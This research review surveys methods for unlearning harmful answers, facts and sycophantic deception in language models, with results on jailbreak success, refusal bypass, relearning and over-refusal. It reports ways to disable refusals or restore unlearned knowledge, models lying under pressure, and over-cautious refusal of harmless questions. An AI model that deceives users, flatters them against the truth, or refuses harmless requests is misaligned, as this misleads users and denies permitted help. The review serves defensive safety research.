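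Refusal training generalizes to unseen harmful requests when they come without an adversarial prompt. In the first version of the study, the older model Vicuna 7B answered 7% of such requests in one collection and 18% in another, and refusal training reduced these figures to 1% and 2%. With adversarial prompts, however, attacks still succeeded on 57% of the requests the model had trained on and 69% of unseen ones, compared with 1.4% and 4.4% after Safe Unlearning. After refusal training, adding an adversarial prompt therefore raised the success rate much more than switching to unseen requests did.

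These averages make the defense look stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker. The first version also reports how many requests drew a harmful answer in at least one of 21 forms, one plain and 20 adversarial. For Vicuna after Safe Unlearning, this was 45% of the unseen requests in one collection and 41% in the other. For an earlier Mistral model, it was 70% and 60%. The researchers think the true figures are considerably lower, because many answers the classifier flagged expressed agreement without describing any harmful action. After refusal training, the figure was between 97% and 100%.

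### Similar answers to dissimilar prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the result to harmful answers being much more alike than the adversarial prompts that draw them out. The prompts vary widely, so a model that learns to refuse one kind may not recognize another. Some advice in the answers, such as using a fake ID, applies to many crimes, and the answers also open with the same few phrases. A suppression term that acts on the answers can therefore affect requests that look nothing like the forget set.

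The researchers support this with plots of the models' hidden states. Plain harmful requests formed one group, but the same requests inside adversarial prompts formed new ones. When the researchers fed the model harmful answers without the requests, those answers grouped together, apart from harmless answers. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and the grouping does not by itself show that it causes the ripple effect.

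Changes in individual word probabilities are more direct evidence. After unlearning, the probability Vicuna gave to a word in the stock opening "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.42 to about one in a hundred billion when the phrase began an answer to an unseen harmful request. The model had unlearned the phrase only in a harmful context, since the probability for a similar opening in an answer about Christmas traditions hardly changed, from 0.950 to 0.934.

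Perplexity shows how far the suppression extends into an answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model gives the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. For Qwen2.5 32B, the perplexity of harmful answers was 1.94 before any defense, 1.94 after refusal training, and 281 million after Safe Unlearning. For Vicuna, the perplexity of answers to unseen requests rose from 3.4 to about 110,000.

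Safe Unlearning must have reduced probabilities throughout the answers, because a change to the opening alone could not produce such numbers. In a 300-token answer, reducing the first token's probability from one half to one in a hundred billion raises the perplexity by only about 9%.

The increase is also much larger than forgetting would require. A model that chose every token at random from Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 would have a perplexity of about 150,000. A model that had never seen a harmful answer would still assign high probability to most of the words in one, since they are ordinary English. Safe Unlearning therefore produces a model that strongly avoids harmful answers, which is very different from Triantafillou and colleagues' ideal of a model trained without any examples of the behavior.

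The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for both training and the perplexity test, which weakens the perplexity evidence. Part of the increase in perplexity on unseen requests may come from unlearning that model's style. The attack success rates do not have this problem, because they depend on what the edited model writes.

### Is it the suppression or the refusals that generalize?

Safe Unlearning also trains on refusals, so its success alone does not show that unlearning harmful answers causes the generalization. Refusal training alone left most attacks on Llama working, so the term that suppresses harmful answers is the more likely cause. When the researchers instead removed the refusal term, Llama and Mistral responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition rather than harmful answers.

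Representation misdirection (RMU) and Circuit Breaker, which act on hidden states, also generalized to unseen requests without any loss term for refusals, though Circuit Breaker often produced nonsense under attack. In the first version of the study, the researchers replaced the suppression term with gradient ascent that stops at a threshold. Attacks on Vicuna then succeeded 6% of the time on one collection of unseen requests, compared with 12% for direct preference optimization (DPO) and 69% for refusal training. So suppression accounts for most of the generalization, and the refusal term mainly trains the model to produce a sensible response.

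Suppression does not always generalize this well. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) prepared four small models for medical use and applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples, with medical data as the retain set. They added no refusal training, but their system returned a fixed refusal whenever the model's output probabilities were close to uniform. They tested requests from the same two collections as the first version of the ripple study, both plain and combined with 20 kinds of adversarial prompt. The success rate of plain requests fell to zero on all four models. The table gives the success rate of adversarial prompts on one of the collections.

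| Model | Medical training only | With unlearning | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.3% | 25.5% | 3.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.2% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.9% | 42.1% | 28.6% |

The medical training made the models more vulnerable. Unlearning reduced this vulnerability in every model, though barely in the largest, and DPO reduced it more each time. In three of the four cases, the unlearned model was still more vulnerable than the original had been before the medical training.

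A forget set 400 times as large as the ripple study's gave a weaker result. The two studies used different models, retain sets and losses, so the reason is unclear. Still, a large number of harmful examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong result. The first version of the ripple study reduced the success rate on Vicuna to 7.7% with only 20 harmful requests.

Sasaki and colleagues solved the problem by trying to remove everything outside a chosen field, harmful or not. Their method pushes the model toward uniform output on text it generates itself, while training it to keep its medical skills. Adversarial prompts then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. Because the method removes so broadly, it is suitable only for a specialized model.

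### What the ripple effect costs

Safe Unlearning also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama refused 4.0% of them before unlearning and 29.6% after. Mistral's rate rose from 2.8% to 7.2%.

The suppression term may not be the main cause of this over-refusal. In the first version of the study, Vicuna refused 8% of the XSTest questions with no defense, 30% after refusal training and 24% after Safe Unlearning. The corresponding rates for the earlier Mistral model were 4%, 26% and 20%. Refusal training, which has no suppression term, produced more over-refusal than Safe Unlearning in both models, even though it gave much less protection.

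The researchers found almost no damage when they tested harmless uses of related knowledge. GPT-4o read each harmful request and its answer, then wrote a harmless question that drew on similar knowledge. For example, it turned a guide to spreading malware into a question about how to test and distribute a program. The two models gave useful answers to 97 and 99 of 100 such questions. But a question about distributing a program contains nothing alarming and needs little of what the harmful answer contained. The XSTest questions are closer to harmful requests, at least in their wording, and Llama refused almost three in ten of them.

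The models kept their general ability as long as training included a retain set. Qwen2.5 32B scored 7.51 out of 10 for conversation quality before Safe Unlearning and 7.55 after. Without the retain term, Llama scored 3.23 instead of 6.78.

### Where harmful answers have little in common

If the ripple effect depends on resemblance between answers, it should be weak for harms whose answers differ from each other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe three such kinds of harm.

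The first is harm that draws on dispersed knowledge. The researchers sampled two sets of instructions for the same weapon and found that the materials and steps largely overlapped, but two sampled persuasive articles that played down a genocide used different arguments. Unlearning one such article is therefore unlikely to stop the model from writing the other, let alone an article on a different subject.

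The second kind is implicit harm, where the text contains nothing openly dangerous. The third is harm that depends on a policy, so one service may allow an answer that another forbids. In both cases, the wording may not show whether an answer is harmful. This is a practical form of Yoon and colleagues' objection that "harmful behavior" has no fixed scope until someone defines it.

Flattery and deception can take very different forms from one conversation to the next, so they may be more like the persuasive articles than the weapon instructions. The ripple study did not test either behavior.

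### Looking for a shared mechanism

Harmful answers on different subjects might also depend on the same parts of the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* by *pruning*, or setting chosen weights to zero. Unlike the methods above, pruning doesn't train the model further, so it tests what the existing weights do.

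They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, let $\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. A first-order approximation gives the effect of removing a single weight $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w = 0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

The researchers scored each weight by $w\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, averaged over the harmful answers. A weight with a strongly negative score supports harmful answers, since removing it would make them less likely. The researchers left weights with positive scores alone because those weights work against harmful answers.

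Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. The researchers therefore computed the same score on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring its sign, and spared the weights that mattered most there. With $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ for the top share $q$ of weights by the first score and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ for the top share $p$ by the second, they pruned

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p).$$

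This came to about 0.0005% of a model's weights. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, and only answers that both complied and gave specific, relevant information scored high.

### Does pruning for one harm reduce another?

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one category of harm, then tested the pruned model on another. The test covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. Some requests belong to two categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data, so the researchers removed the overlap from both the pruning and the test data. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others.

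The weights chosen for different categories overlapped consistently, but they barely overlapped with the weights chosen for answering trivia questions. Two controls make it unlikely that deleting just any small set of weights would have had the same effect. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmful answers nor general ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmful answers less.

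The researchers also tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, but this reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method cannot isolate every ability. This result is consistent with the uneven results for skills in Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's experiment, where training against one skill often damaged others.

The pruned weights do not contain everything that harmful answers require. When the researchers disabled refusals and added a second attack, the best pruning settings for Llama reduced the harmfulness score by 97% on requests from the dataset that supplied the pruning examples. Under the same attacks, the setting they adopted reduced the score only from 0.67 to 0.35 on requests from a different dataset. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored much of the ability to produce harmful answers, although some answers copied the form of harmful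 instructions without usable content.

The weights are also not all in one place. The researchers looked for a short run of consecutive layers where pruning would work as well as it did across the whole model. They found one for refusal, covering 11% to 16% of the layers, but none for harmful answers. This raises a difficulty for methods such as the one proposed in *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which traces a harmful token to the most influential layer and edits that layer.

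A model may recognize different harms in different ways and still use many of the same weights to write about them. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the directions in the hidden states that correspond to harmfulness could vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal directions were more consistent. These directions concern how a model judges a request, whereas Orgad and colleagues studied the weights that produce an answer. They found that judging requests and producing answers are largely separate. Pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger, once the researchers had bypassed their refusals.

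### The role of earlier safety training

The shared weights were much easier to remove from models that had already received safety training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The first results column is for an attack that gets past refusals, and the second is for the same attack after they also disabled refusals inside the model.

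| Model | Attack alone | Refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 47.1% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

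The OLMo models are successive stages of one training run. After supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, pruning worked mainly by making it refuse more, so most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers disabled refusals. After preference training, where the model learns to prefer good answers to bad ones, the benefit remained even with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first adds a tendency to refuse and later concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. They caution that they did not control the training, so something other than preference training may be responsible. Model size also matters, since they could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

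The result for Mistral, which had received no explicit safety training, complicates the account of the ripple effect. Pruning could not find a small set of weights that produced Mistral's harmful answers, yet Safe Unlearning generalized well on it. Unlearning may generalize without such a set existing beforehand, because fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights and the harmful answers are alike enough for the change to carry over. Alternatively, Mistral may have depended more on the refusals it had just learned. Disabling refusals in a model after Safe Unlearning would help to decide between these explanations.

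### Pruning also makes models over-cautious

Standard tests of general ability showed little damage from pruning, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so this is a likely place for side effects. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70.1% after it. The Qwen models still answered but often apologized first. The 14-billion-parameter model apologized in 73.0% of its responses and refused 1.4%, and the larger one apologized in 45.9% and refused 0.5%. Neither model had done so before pruning.

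The models also refused to discuss harm even when the purpose was protective. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the smaller Qwen model refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% of the time afterward. The pruned model could still explain the harm when the researchers bypassed the refusal, but the quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5.

In both studies, the side effects were worst on Llama 3.1 8B. It refused far more XSTest questions than Mistral after Safe Unlearning, and far more financial questions than Qwen after pruning. So even if a method doesn't make one model refuse harmless requests, it may make another do so.

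## Does the removal hold when the wording, format or language changes?

With the best methods, unlearning carries over to harmful requests on new subjects. Users can also keep the subject but reword the question, make it multiple-choice or translate it. Researchers have measured the effect of these changes best for facts, because a fact has the same right answer in every format. Their results are only a point of comparison for removing a behavior, since someone who wants to do that usually wants the model to keep the facts.

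### Facts in a new format

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the term *form-dependent bias* for unlearning that works mainly in the format of the forget set. Its benchmark, ORT, tests whether a model has forgotten 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. The benchmark has four kinds of question: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, the same sentence with four lettered options, and a plain question that the model must answer one character at a time. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

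Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse questions about the person whose information is being removed, with answers such as "I don't have that information." DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO train it to assign a lower probability to a short biography of the person. The table shows how much each of the four methods reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B.

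| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Rejection tuning and DPO worked best on plain questions, the format used in training. The other two methods worked about equally well on plain and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the answer was a letter or a string of single characters. Ye and colleagues infer that these methods suppress particular tokens and leave much of the knowledge in place.

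A model that had forgotten everything would still give the right multiple-choice letter a probability of about 25%. The original probability was 71%, so complete forgetting would appear in the multiple-choice column as a reduction of 65%, not 100%. Gradient ascent achieved almost a third of that reduction, and rejection tuning less than a tenth.

Rejection tuning also suppressed facts about people the model was supposed to remember, nearly as much as facts about those it was supposed to forget. The reductions for the people it was supposed to remember were 48%, 29%, 5% and 14% in the four formats. The model had mostly learned to refuse plain questions regardless of whom they were about.

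Mistral 7B also had a format gap, but it affected different methods. In multiple choice, the two refusal methods reduced the probability by about 11%, and the two suppression methods by only about 3%. So suppression does not always carry over to new formats better than refusal.

Ye and colleagues propose editing one layer so that the model's internal representation of Stephen King becomes that of someone else, such as Donald Trump. On Llama, this method beat the other four in every format, though the reduction ranged from 71% on plain questions to 25% in multiple choice. The method requires a name to redirect, which a behavior like flattery doesn't have.

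### Rewording, inference and layout

Rewording a question seems to matter less than changing its format. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduced UGBench in *Erasing Without Remembering* to test 13 unlearning methods on reworded questions, aliases, reversed questions and questions that require one more step of reasoning. They conclude that existing methods generalize poorly, but in many of their tests the model had hardly forgotten the original question either. After NPO, Llama 2 7B's answers about Harry Potter still overlapped with the correct ones by 92.5% on the original questions and 91.7% on reworded ones, compared with 44% and 41% for a model that had never trained on those facts. Unlearning this weak provides little evidence about whether stronger unlearning would carry over.

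Their results for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters are more informative, because unlearning had more effect on that model. Across eight methods, the overlap was 56% to 63% on the original questions and 55% to 67% on reworded ones, but 72% to 76% on questions with an extra step. For example, a model that has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to answer when asked for the son's birthday. The questions with an extra step may have been easier to begin with, which would explain some of the difference.

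Wang and colleagues also propose a method that adds noise to the words the model is most sensitive to, typically the subject's name, and trains the model on the confused output that results. On reworded questions about invented authors, it lowered the probability of the right answer to 32%, compared with 53% for the best existing method and 12% for a model never trained on those authors. Like redirection, it works best when the target has a name.

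Refusals can depend on even smaller changes. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made models unlearn hazardous biology and then checked whether they consistently said they did not know the answers. After representation misdirection (RMU) and then training to say "I don't know", one model refused 63% of the questions when first asked, but it refused only 26% of the questions both the first time and when asked again.

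They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions and made minor changes to the prompt's layout. How often the same model chose that option varied with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the original model. The original chose it only 3% of the time, so its rate had little room to vary.

After gradient ascent or NPO, models very often chose "I don't know" because it was the fifth and last option. They continued to choose the last option when Gu and colleagues replaced "I don't know" with a sentence about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

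### Unlearning the form of a sentence

*Relearning*, the return of unlearned material after a little further training, may help explain why the form of the forget set matters so much. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B forget ten invented authors, then tested it on questions that described an author and asked for the full name. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets: other questions about the same ten authors, which matched the test's subject, or requests for the full names of different authors, which matched its form.

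They measured the similarity of two texts $s_1$ and $s_2$ by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other and $|s|$ is a text's length. The same-form data had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the same-subject data 0.23.

The same-form data brought back more of the forgotten names than the same-subject data with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-subject data restored none of the names, even though it included the authors' names. The same-form data restored names within a few updates.

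Yoon and colleagues trace this to the stock phrases that opened most of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning reduced the probability of those words more than that of the names. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

Paraphrasing the questions in the forget set largely solved the problem. With varied questions, supplying the opening produced the name in 30% of cases after 25 steps of unlearning and in none later. After 50 steps, the same-form data no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of the facts it was meant to retain. So some form-dependence comes from forget sets whose examples all look alike, and developers can avoid it by varying the wording.

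Refusal training again held up less well than gradient ascent and NPO. Models trained to say "I don't know", with or without DPO, recovered almost all the names within a few steps of same-form training. Harmful answers have stock openings too, so a behavioral forget set could have the same weakness. Safe Unlearning largely avoided it by suppressing the whole answer.

### Facts in another language

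In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions about invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on the facts in one language, made it unlearn two of the 200 authors in one language, and questioned it in all five. Their main unlearning method was DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. A separate model judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

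A model that had learned the facts in one language scored only 4 to 16 out of 100 when questioned in another, so those scores could hardly fall. Questions in the language the facts were taught in are therefore the informative ones, and the table shows how Qwen2.5 7B's scores on them changed after unlearning in each language.

| Taught and questioned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
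|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning was nearly complete in the language the developers used and usually weak in other languages. Xiang and colleagues found that it carried over best between languages that share a script and family. Script seems to matter more than family in these figures. Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts taught in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and little effect on facts taught in Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet. Five languages are too few to settle this. The effect also depends on direction. Unlearning in English reduced the German score by 41 points,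 while unlearning in German reduced the English score by 17.

The Turkish model could answer only 11% of the English questions, yet unlearning in English removed more than half of its score in Turkish. The model probably connects an English question to the fact but cannot express the answer in English. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English, which supports this explanation.

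Much of the forgetting was also reversible without further training. Xiang and colleagues made a second copy of the model unlearn different authors and recorded the average shift in its hidden states. Subtracting that shift from the first model's hidden states while it answered restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. A shift computed from English questions also helped recover knowledge in the other languages. These figures are upper limits because the researchers used the forgotten questions to choose how strongly to apply the shift. An attacker would also need access to the model's internal states.

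### Toxicity in another language

English-only training against toxic text carried over to other languages far better. Li, Yong and Bach (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models the openings of texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each opening. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

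| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained fewer than 2% of those models' weights but all the weights of the two smallest models. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Every model's continuations also became somewhat less fluent.

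Li and colleagues found neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training in English made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in languages absent from the training data. The reduction was larger for languages that the model aligned well with English, as measured by how reliably it matched sentences with their translations.

Removing other unwanted behaviors carries over less easily. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions had a limited effect in other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text. This may be because refusing depends on recognizing the request, while the toxicity training acted on the model's output.

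### From one misleading cue to another

Sycophancy can be tested in a similar way, by changing the cue that leads the model to a wrong answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning and answers to questions without any misleading cue. They then added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen option to the same questions and trained the model to give its original responses. This is target-based fine-tuning, with the same kind of target that Tang and Khanna later used.

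The training covered only that one cue, while the test used new question sets and eight more cues. For most cues, the score is how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, the score is how often the answer changed. A control model received further training on its own answers to questions without cues.

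| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Chat already shows the model giving a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
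| Examples of bets suggest judging by the outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%. The effect of the eight other cues fell by 37% on average, from 43 to 27 points. The control alone lowered it to 38, so about a third of the 16-point drop came from further training of any kind.

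Training GPT-3.5 on stated opinions also made it less likely to give in when asked "Are you sure?", as it changed correct answers 17% of the time instead of 50%. This result is important because giving in to doubt seems to have its own mechanism in other models, so the training might not have affected it.

The training failed when the bias came from the order of two options. Options always have to appear in some order, and Chua and colleagues suggest that the training failed because the prompt contained no misleading text that the model could learn to ignore. The training also did not make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions.

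Variety in the training data helped, as it did with forgotten names. Training on 64 slightly different versions of the suggestion, written by GPT-4, reduced bias on the other cues by an average of 37%, compared with 20% for training on only one version. The benefit also carried over between formats, since training on direct answers alone reduced bias in step-by-step reasoning by 30%.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the models on science and reasoning questions and tested them on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The models followed users' wrong suggestions less often and scored no worse when the questions came without suggestions.

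They also tried a version that makes hidden states consistent instead of words. With $h_\theta$ for the hidden states of the model in training and $h_0$ for those of the original, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(\text{prompt with cue}) - h_0(\text{prompt without cue}) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over all layers and over the text that the two prompts share at the end. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training on words, but gave less protection against jailbreaks. DPO was extremely effective on the smallest Gemma model and the least effective method on Gemini. In the sycophancy tests, Irpan and colleagues used the same kind of cue for training and testing. They therefore confirm for newer models that the training reaches new questions, but not that it reaches new cues.

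### Do behaviors carry over better than facts?

The language results suggest that removing a behavior carries over better than removing facts. Both studies used DPO in English, and toxicity fell sharply across 17 languages while facts taught in Chinese or Russian mostly survived. But the experiments differ in almost everything else. Li and colleagues used 24,576 training pairs to reduce toxicity, while Xiang and colleagues tried to remove facts using 40 questions in each forget set. The toxicity training could suppress every kind of toxic text, whereas the other study had to remove facts about two authors and preserve facts about 198 very similar ones. The models had also learned toxicity during their original training on text in many languages, but had learned the facts about the authors shortly before unlearning, in a single language.

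Toxicity and factual knowledge are also measured differently. A toxicity score can fall because the model switches to another subject, whatever it is. A fact remains in the model if there is any way to retrieve it, so factual tests are better at revealing what survives unlearning. A behavior that has become rare can still appear under an untested cue or format.

The evidence on behavior is thinnest for changes in format. Chua et al. and Irpan et al. changed the cue or the subject, but measured sycophancy almost entirely by having the model choose between given options. A model that no longer picks the option its user favors could still praise the user's bad essay. Unlearning of facts held up least well when the format switched between free answers and lettered options.

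The poor transfer of refusals between languages also shows that a removal doesn't always carry over just because its target is a behavior. Transfer may depend more on what the training acts on. Toxic text has common features across languages, and the network seems to represent them in shared neurons. But a fact can be output as a name in one format and as the letter A in another, and a refusal works only if the model recognizes the request. This would explain most of the results above, though not Mistral's, where refusal training carried over to multiple choice better than suppression did.

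## What happens to benign behavior close to the unlearned one?

Unlearning that carries over to new prompts can also change a model's responses to prompts where the developers wanted no change. For instance, models that had lost their harmful answers also refused some harmless questions that sounded dangerous or concerned personal finance. Deception is even closer to benign behavior, because system prompts can tell a model to flatter its user in one conversation and, in another, to keep a birthday surprise from the user or write without commas. A model that stopped deceiving because it had learned to ignore system prompts would fail at those benign tasks too. Tang and Khanna measured how much deception each method removed and what else it removed.

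### A forget set of the model's own deceptions

The researchers used two open models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1). Both write out their reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Each example in the forget set contains the model's reasoning and answer for one question, both with pressure and without it.

The examples pressured the model in two ways. The sycophancy examples, like the question about Concorde, told the model to agree with the user and included a wrong guess. The other examples came from MASK, an honesty benchmark that gives the model a role with a reason to lie. In one, the model speaks for the drug maker Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled doctors and patients about the risks of OxyContin. R1 said no as the company's spokesperson and yes under a neutral system prompt.

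The forget set included an example only if the answer flipped in this way. R1's answers flipped on 17.6% of the sycophancy candidates, about half of QwQ's rate, and on 7.8% of 1,000 MASK candidates, compared with 10.6% for QwQ. Each method then used up to 500 examples for training. The main test used 120 new questions for R1 and 286 for QwQ. At least 90% of them were about sycophancy, so the main results mostly describe models that were told to agree.

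The filter matters little for removal, because distillation worked about as well on unfiltered examples. R1 also may not have known all the answers it withheld. When the researchers asked R1 the test questions again in the neutral context, it answered correctly most of the time on only 46.7% of them (70.3% for QwQ). They therefore counted a false answer as deceptive only if the same model did not make the same claim in the neutral context.

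### Two targets for one question

In one of R1's examples, the question is which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, and the user suggests Sydney but is unsure. When instructed to agree, R1 said Sydney was absolutely correct and cited a submarine attack on Sydney Harbour in May. Without the instruction or the guess, it worked out that the May attack came too late and answered Darwin.

Counterfactual distillation trains the model to give the Darwin response in the Sydney context. Let $t^H$ and $y^H$ be the honest reasoning and answer, which the original model $\pi_0$ produced in the neutral context $c^-$. The loss is

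$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^H, t^H \mid x, c^+)\right].$$

Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's neutral responses and the edited model's responses under pressure. The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is smallest when they match, which is the stated aim of the unlearning. But the neutral reasoning about Darwin never mentions a user who prefers Sydney or an instruction to agree, because neither was in the prompt when the original model wrote it. So the edited model learns to reason as if its context were empty.

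Tang and Khanna's own method, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), adds a short passage $a(c^+)$ to the start of the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aware}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^H,\; a(c^+) \oplus t^H \mid x, c^+)\right],$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. In the Australian example, the added passage notes that the system prompt calls for agreement and that the user suggests Sydney. It then says that agreeing with something false would be dishonest, and resolves to work the question out on its merits and answer politely. The reasoning about Darwin and the answer follow unchanged.

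PACT's second term is a retain set of benign system prompts. With $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the user's message and $r$ for the original model's response,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid s, u)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PACT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{aware}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}.$$

The researchers wrote 390 such prompts, which ask the model to use a particular format, adopt a persona or keep a secret. The models themselves wrote all the target responses, except for the added passage, which came in a few paraphrased versions.

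### How much deception went away

The models answered each test question three times. A program flagged the question if any visible answer asserted the user's false claim, and the language model Claude then judged which flagged cases were real deception. The table shows the rate of deception under pressure, as judged by Claude, and how often the program found the right answer.

| Method | R1, deceptive | QwQ, deceptive | R1, correct | QwQ, correct |
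|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% | 66.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 5.5% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 0.7% | 53.3% | 75.9% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 45.8% | 68.9% |

PACT is more accurate than the program's scores suggest, because its answers often mention the user's claim in order to correct it, and the program gave those answers no credit. The judge marked PACT correct 49.2% of the time on R1 and 73.1% on QwQ, nearly identical to its accuracy without pressure.

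NPO removed nearly all the judged deception on QwQ, but the model gave the right answer less than a quarter of the time, so a low rate of deception is not enough to show that unlearning succeeded. DPO did better under pressure, but R1 lost 5.7 points on MMLU and QwQ's accuracy on neutral questions fell by 6.7 points.

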